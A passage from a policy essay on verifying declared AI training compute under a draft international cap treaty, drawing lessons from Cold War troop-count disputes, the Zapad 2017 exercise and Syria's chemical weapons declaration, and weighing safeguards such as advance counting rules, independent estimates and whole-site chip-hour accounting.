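| Using another model to write artificial training text | 1.5 × 10²³ | 1.03 × 10²⁴ |
| A branch of the main training that the developer abandoned | 1.0 × 10²³ | 1.13 × 10²⁴ |

The state could declare any of the four totals and produce genuine records for every operation in it. Two of the totals are under the cap and two are over.

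The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues defines post-training as a separate training run with its own cap of 10²³ FLOP, and has no rule for adding linked runs together. On a plain reading, the main training and the later training in the table are both lawful. So would be a main run of 9.5 × 10²³ FLOP followed by 9 × 10²² of post-training, although the finished model would have used 1.04 × 10²⁴. A rival could fairly object that the danger comes from the finished model, however many runs produced it. The drafters saw part of the problem and restricted research into training methods "specifically optimized to evade the computational thresholds", but that restriction doesn't specify how to count compute across linked runs.

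Even neutral experts disagree about whether to count the compute spent generating **synthetic data** (artificial text). Erben and colleagues would leave it out because a developer can reuse the same text to train other models, as it can with text written by people. They acknowledge that a recital of the EU's AI Act counts it. The draft treaty covers any process that "optimizes an AI's parameters" and doesn't mention making data. A state that left this compute out could cite the draft's wording, and its accuser could cite the recital.

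The answer is clearer when a model generates its own training data as it learns. AlphaGo Zero, which mastered the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to search for each move and only about 10¹¹ to learn from it. A developer that counted only the learning would report less than 0.2 per cent of the total. Erben and colleagues would also count the search, because the positions it produced were useful mainly to that version of the program. The draft treaty also lists self-play as a form of training.

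Combined models raise a similar question. Suppose a developer builds a new model out of two existing ones that each took 6 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Together they total 1.2 × 10²⁴, which is over the cap, but either one alone is under it. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the largest component when developers start from existing models, since combining models may not add much capability. They concede that this could hide compute and that regulators might later have to add everything up. For merged specialised versions of one model, they would count the shared training once and add the rest.

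They also let developers skip detailed tracking of minor work if it comes to less than 20 per cent of the total. That sensibly saves paperwork under the EU's threshold, where they expect the differences that matter to be much larger. Near a prohibition, though, the untracked work could determine whether a run broke the limit. If a state tracked 9 × 10²³ FLOP and left out almost 20 per cent of the total, the true figure would be about 1.12 × 10²⁴.

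### The Warsaw Pact's troop figures

During the Cold War, NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, had a long dispute over a declared baseline. In 1973 they began meeting in Vienna to negotiate cuts to their armies in Central Europe. NATO wanted a common ceiling of about 700,000 ground troops for each side, so how much each had to cut depended on how many troops it started with. The Pact refused to give its number for more than two years, then declared 805,000 in June 1976.

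Western estimates of the Pact's forces were far higher. In a briefing that August, the CIA (1976) put the Pact at 950,000 ground troops in Central Europe and NATO at 790,000, though it may not have counted exactly the same categories as the Pact. On the CIA's figures, NATO would have had to cut 90,000 troops and the Pact 250,000. On the Pact's own figure, it would have had to cut only 105,000, almost the same as NATO.

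The West had given its estimate before the Pact gave its own figure. UK Parliament's *NATO and Warsaw Pact force levels* records the British defence secretary putting NATO at about 780,000 and the Pact at about 150,000 more. But Western estimates had also changed. An *Editorial Note* in the State Department's history of the talks quotes a complaint in a July 1973 White House memorandum that the American data was "turning to jelly". The CIA had just found at least 70,000, and possibly 120,000, more Soviet ground troops in the area. A Soviet negotiator who knew this could reasonably have asked why the latest American figure deserved more trust than the previous one.

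Each side also had to decide who counted as a soldier. The CIA (1973) left internal security personnel out of its estimates for the talks, and NATO's 1977 notes for its own reporting forms left out paramilitary forces. These omissions would have lowered the Western count of Pact troops, so they cannot explain why it was higher than the Pact's own count. But because of them, the negotiators needed to know which units each total included before they could compare the two, and neither side could visit the other's barracks and count.

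The Pact had reasons to prefer a low figure, though they don't prove that the figure was a lie. Christoph Bluth, a professor of international studies, found using newly available archives that the Pact wanted to keep its military advantages while limiting West Germany's forces.

The dispute over data continued into the 1980s. In December 1985 the Western countries stopped insisting that the two sides agree on troop numbers before the first cuts, and asked for stricter inspections instead. The Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Data on Conventional Forces May Ease Talks* reports that the talks still ended after 15 years without any result.

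In early 1989, as new talks approached, the Warsaw Pact published much fuller figures for all of Europe. According to the Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data*, the Pact claimed 3.6 million troops for itself and 3.7 million for NATO, whereas NATO had given 3.1 million for the Pact and 2.2 million for itself. Most of the difference came from the Pact counting navies and air forces, which NATO had left out. An American official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sees Massaging of Numbers in Warsaw Pact Data* called it misleading to include forces that might have missions outside Europe. Counting only ground forces also suited NATO, because it was stronger at sea.

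A dispute between the United States and China over a training run could stall in the same way, since each could veto a decision that accepted the other's figure. They would have one advantage over the negotiators in Vienna, because the draft allows inspectors into declared data centres. The Western change of position in 1985 is also worth copying, which here would mean measuring the next run with better meters even if the two governments cannot agree about last year's.

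### Zapad 2017 and the 13,000 limit

In September 2017, Russia and Belarus held a joint military exercise called Zapad, for which they declared 12,700 troops. Under the Vienna Document, a set of rules that European and North American states adopted to make their military activities less alarming to each other, a country must announce an exercise of 9,000 troops in advance. It must also invite foreign observers if the exercise reaches 13,000 troops, which was 300 more than the two countries declared.

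Western estimates were several times higher. Shortly before the exercise, Germany's defence minister, Ursula von der Leyen, said it would involve more than 100,000 troops. Part of the disagreement was over which drills belonged to the exercise. The Vienna Document's limits apply to forces taking part in the same exercise under a single operational command. Russia held other drills around the same time, and many Western analysts counted those troops as part of Zapad. The declared figure could have been roughly right if the drills really were separate, but it was much too low if one plan covered them all.

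A figure just below a limit is weak evidence of cheating, though it invites suspicion. An army that wanted to obey the rules and avoid hosting observers might also plan for 12,700. Similarly, a careful developer with a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP might plan a training run of 9.8 × 10²³, because a run above the cap would be illegal and a smaller one would produce a less useful model. Inspectors should check such a run more closely but shouldn't treat its size as a sign of cheating.

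A treaty that limits "a training run" without saying when linked runs count as one leaves that decision to whoever files the declaration. More accurate measurement cannot settle the question later, because both sides may already agree on which chips ran on which days.

### Syria's changing declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. An international operation shipped them out of the country, and the whole declared stockpile had been destroyed by January 2016.

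Syria's declaration was incomplete. In 2014 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention, set up a team to examine it. That year Syria added a facility for making the poison ricin, and it went on to amend the declaration at least 17 times. In April 2017 another sarin attack killed scores of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and investigators from the UN and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible. By 2024 the OPCW's team had raised 26 issues with the declaration and resolved seven. The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified chemical agents and munitions.

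President Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and the new authorities let OPCW inspectors back in. In 2025 the organisation said that more than 100 sites beyond those Assad had declared might have been part of the chemical weapons programme. There was still no reliable list of what Syria had made, nearly twelve years after its first declaration.

Syria's incomplete declaration led to the destruction of 1,300 tonnes of dangerous chemicals, but it also gave a misleading impression of success. In July 2014, after the last declared chemicals had left Syria, US Secretary of State John Kerry said that the deal had removed 100 per cent of the country's chemical weapons. At most, that was true of the weapons Syria had declared. A treaty body that reports "all declared runs complied with the cap" could mislead people in the same way.

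Patient questioning exposed many of the gaps, partly because chemical programmes leave physical traces that last for years. A training run leaves mostly data, which its owner can delete. A treaty could give later inspectors a similar chance by requiring developers to keep their code and training data in secure storage. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping such material until methods for examining it improve, and note that this might deter cheating even while the first methods are unreliable. But a gap in the record doesn't always hide a violation, as in Iraq, where inspectors suspected weapons that no longer existed.

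### Which safeguards work against which figures

Some precautions against lying do nothing about a narrow figure:

| Safeguard | False figure | Favourable estimate | Narrow figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting rules agreed in advance | Little help | Helpful if they say which estimate to use | The best protection |
| Independent estimate made first | Helpful if precise | Helpful if precise | Helpful only if it covers the missing work |
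| Random checks on declared work | Strong | Some help | No help |
| An account of the site's whole compute | Strong | Some help | Strong, except for work done elsewhere |
| Cheaper early corrections | Helpful unless the state is determined to cheat | Helpful | Helpful |

### Counting rules agreed in advance

Erben and colleagues propose counting all computation that directly contributes to updating the final model's parameters, unless the rules exclude it. This default is safer than a list of techniques that count, because developers keep inventing new ones. Erben and colleagues admit that a year earlier they would probably not have foreseen how much compute DeepSeek would spend on post-training its R1 model, roughly 20 per cent of the total. Under a list written before R1, a developer might have left out all of this post-training compute and still filed an accurate declaration.

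The treaty should require states to add up all training of the same model, including later training. It should also require each declaration to name any related work it leaves out, with a rough compute figure. For the model in the table, a state that declared 8.8 × 10²³ FLOP would have to mention the artificial text and the abandoned branch. States could still argue over whether these counted, but they would start before the run instead of after an accusation.

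Rules can also limit favourable estimates. If trial runs gave a utilisation of 34 to 41 per cent, the treaty could require the state to plan for 41. The 1,024 chips would then reach the cap before the end of the 28th day, so inspectors could approve a run of 27 days but not 31. This would disadvantage honest developers whose utilisation turned out to be lower. At 35 per cent, the 27-day run would end at about 8.3 × 10²³ FLOP, with a sixth of the permitted compute unused. The developer could ask for more days once real measurements were available.

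No set of rules will cover everything, and the United States or China could use its veto to keep a gap that suited it. If states had to disclose what they leave out, the other members could at least see how large the gap had become.

### An estimate made before anyone opens the declaration

The draft makes it hard to keep the declared total from the analysts who are meant to check it. Inspectors have to read the state's estimate before they approve a run, and the technical body shares information about declared runs with the United States and China. The body would need a separate team of analysts who saw the meter readings but not the declaration. The team and the state could each file a hash of their figures, so that neither could revise them after seeing the other's.

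An estimate based only on chips and days would not expose the false total for the run declared at 35 per cent, because the estimate's range includes both that total and the true one. Good power and network records might narrow the range enough to reveal the difference. If they don't, the independent estimate would keep the state's figure from influencing the analysts but would not give them grounds to reject it.

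In the Vienna talks, the West had its own estimate of the Pact's army before the Pact declared anything, and the dispute still lasted for years. An independent estimate is persuasive only if the other side can examine how the analysts made it, which intelligence agencies often will not allow. A team inside the treaty body that used data from the site's own meters could show how it reached its estimate.

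### Random checks and whole-site accounts

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight sets of proposals for enforcing AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, but only three include rerunning declared work, which Koopmanschap and Barten classify as a way to catch false declarations after the fact. Reruns would be a good test of the run declared at 35 per cent. If the developer had claimed fewer training tokens than it used, it would have to hide the difference in its checkpoints and logs, and rerunning a random sample of the work might expose it.

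But a narrow figure would pass every rerun, because the declared work took place as described. Inspectors would need to look at what the chips were doing at other times. At 40 per cent utilisation, the later training in the table would occupy the 1,024 chips for little more than two days. If inspectors made 20 checks at random moments over 90 days, they would have about a 40 per cent chance of finding it in progress. They would need about 90 checks to raise that to 90 per cent, and each time they would have to tell training from other work.

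Continuous accounting is therefore more promising, and the draft already allows it at declared sites. All the work in the table would take about 790,000 chip-hours at 40 per cent utilisation. A state that declared only the main training would account for about 560,000 of them and would have to explain the other 230,000, even if its declared figure was accurate. Continuous accounting would not settle whether artificial text should count towards the cap, but the state would have to admit that someone produced the text.

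Declarations are weakest when they cover work that could plausibly have used almost any amount of chip time. Baker and colleagues note that utilisation can range from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the type of work, the hardware and the software. A state might therefore attribute unexplained chip-hours to inefficient service to customers. As one alternative to counting chip-hours, Baker and colleagues suggest estimating the chips' operations from their power use and limiting how far these may exceed the operations that the declared work needs. The strictest limit, which allows no excess, would lead to false accusations against any developer that repeats calculations to save memory.

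A site's account also doesn't cover work done elsewhere, and the developer might have bought its synthetic data from a company in another country. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers show where their data came from, which for synthetic data could mean handing over the program that generated it. Inspectors could then ask where that program ran, but they could trace the work only if the other site also kept an account.

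Whole-site accounting can't start until the sites are on a register, and many might not be. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them, but had identified the facilities housing only 15 per cent of the total. Epoch was looking only for large facilities and using public sources, so governments with legal powers should do much better.

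### Making early corrections cheaper

Some bad baselines begin as mistakes. A government may learn months later that a company left some training out of its figures, and it then has to decide whether to say so. Suppose inspectors have a 20 per cent chance of finding the omission, and the penalty is a 60-day ban on new runs. The expected delay from staying silent is then 12 days. A government that cared only about delay would volunteer the correction if doing so meant a five-day delay, but not if it meant a 15-day one.

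Better detection also makes honesty more attractive. If the chance of discovery rose to 50 per cent, the average penalty for silence would be 30 days, and the treaty could set a higher penalty for voluntary corrections without discouraging them. The lower penalty for voluntary corrections should apply only until inspectors start asking questions.

Syria shows the limits of this approach. Its declaration grew mostly as inspectors asked about gaps, and a government still using chemical weapons was never going to volunteer the full truth for a lighter penalty. A discount is useful for honest governments that have made mistakes and for governments that have changed their minds. To stop others from abusing it, the treaty could require a full audit of a state's earlier declarations after several corrections in the same direction.

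A voluntary correction also shouldn't make an illegal run legal. If the undeclared work takes the total over the cap, the developer should still have to stop and hand over the model. The government could escape punishment for the false figure, and other states could treat its report as evidence that it had not ordered the breach.

### Something to contradict

Supporters of declarations can fairly reply that even a false declaration gives investigators something to contradict. The OPCW's team could raise 26 specific issues with Syria because Syria had made specific claims. North Korea's account of a single plutonium operation was easier to disprove than silence would have been. If the state with 1,024 H100s declares 35 per cent utilisation, it must also declare a token count consistent with that figure, which inspectors can test against the checkpoints.

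A state that files a self-serving declaration to protect one number may still give away others. In 1989 the Warsaw Pact claimed equality with NATO in manpower, but it also declared 59,500 tanks, when NATO had estimated 51,500. American officials welcomed the data because the Pact had conceded a huge advantage in land equipment.

The answer is weaker for favourable estimates, because an accuser who proves that utilisation was really 40 per cent has shown only that a reasonable forecast was wrong. It fails when a state declares a narrow figure without disclosing what the figure leaves out. Investigators could check every number in such a declaration, find no mistakes and end up more confident in the state than they should be.

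Requiring states to list related work would solve much of this problem. If a state must declare "no other training of this model" or "no artificial text made for this run", it can't leave something out without making a false statement. Inspectors who later find two unexplained days of training, or the program that generated the text, can then check what they found against a specific claim.
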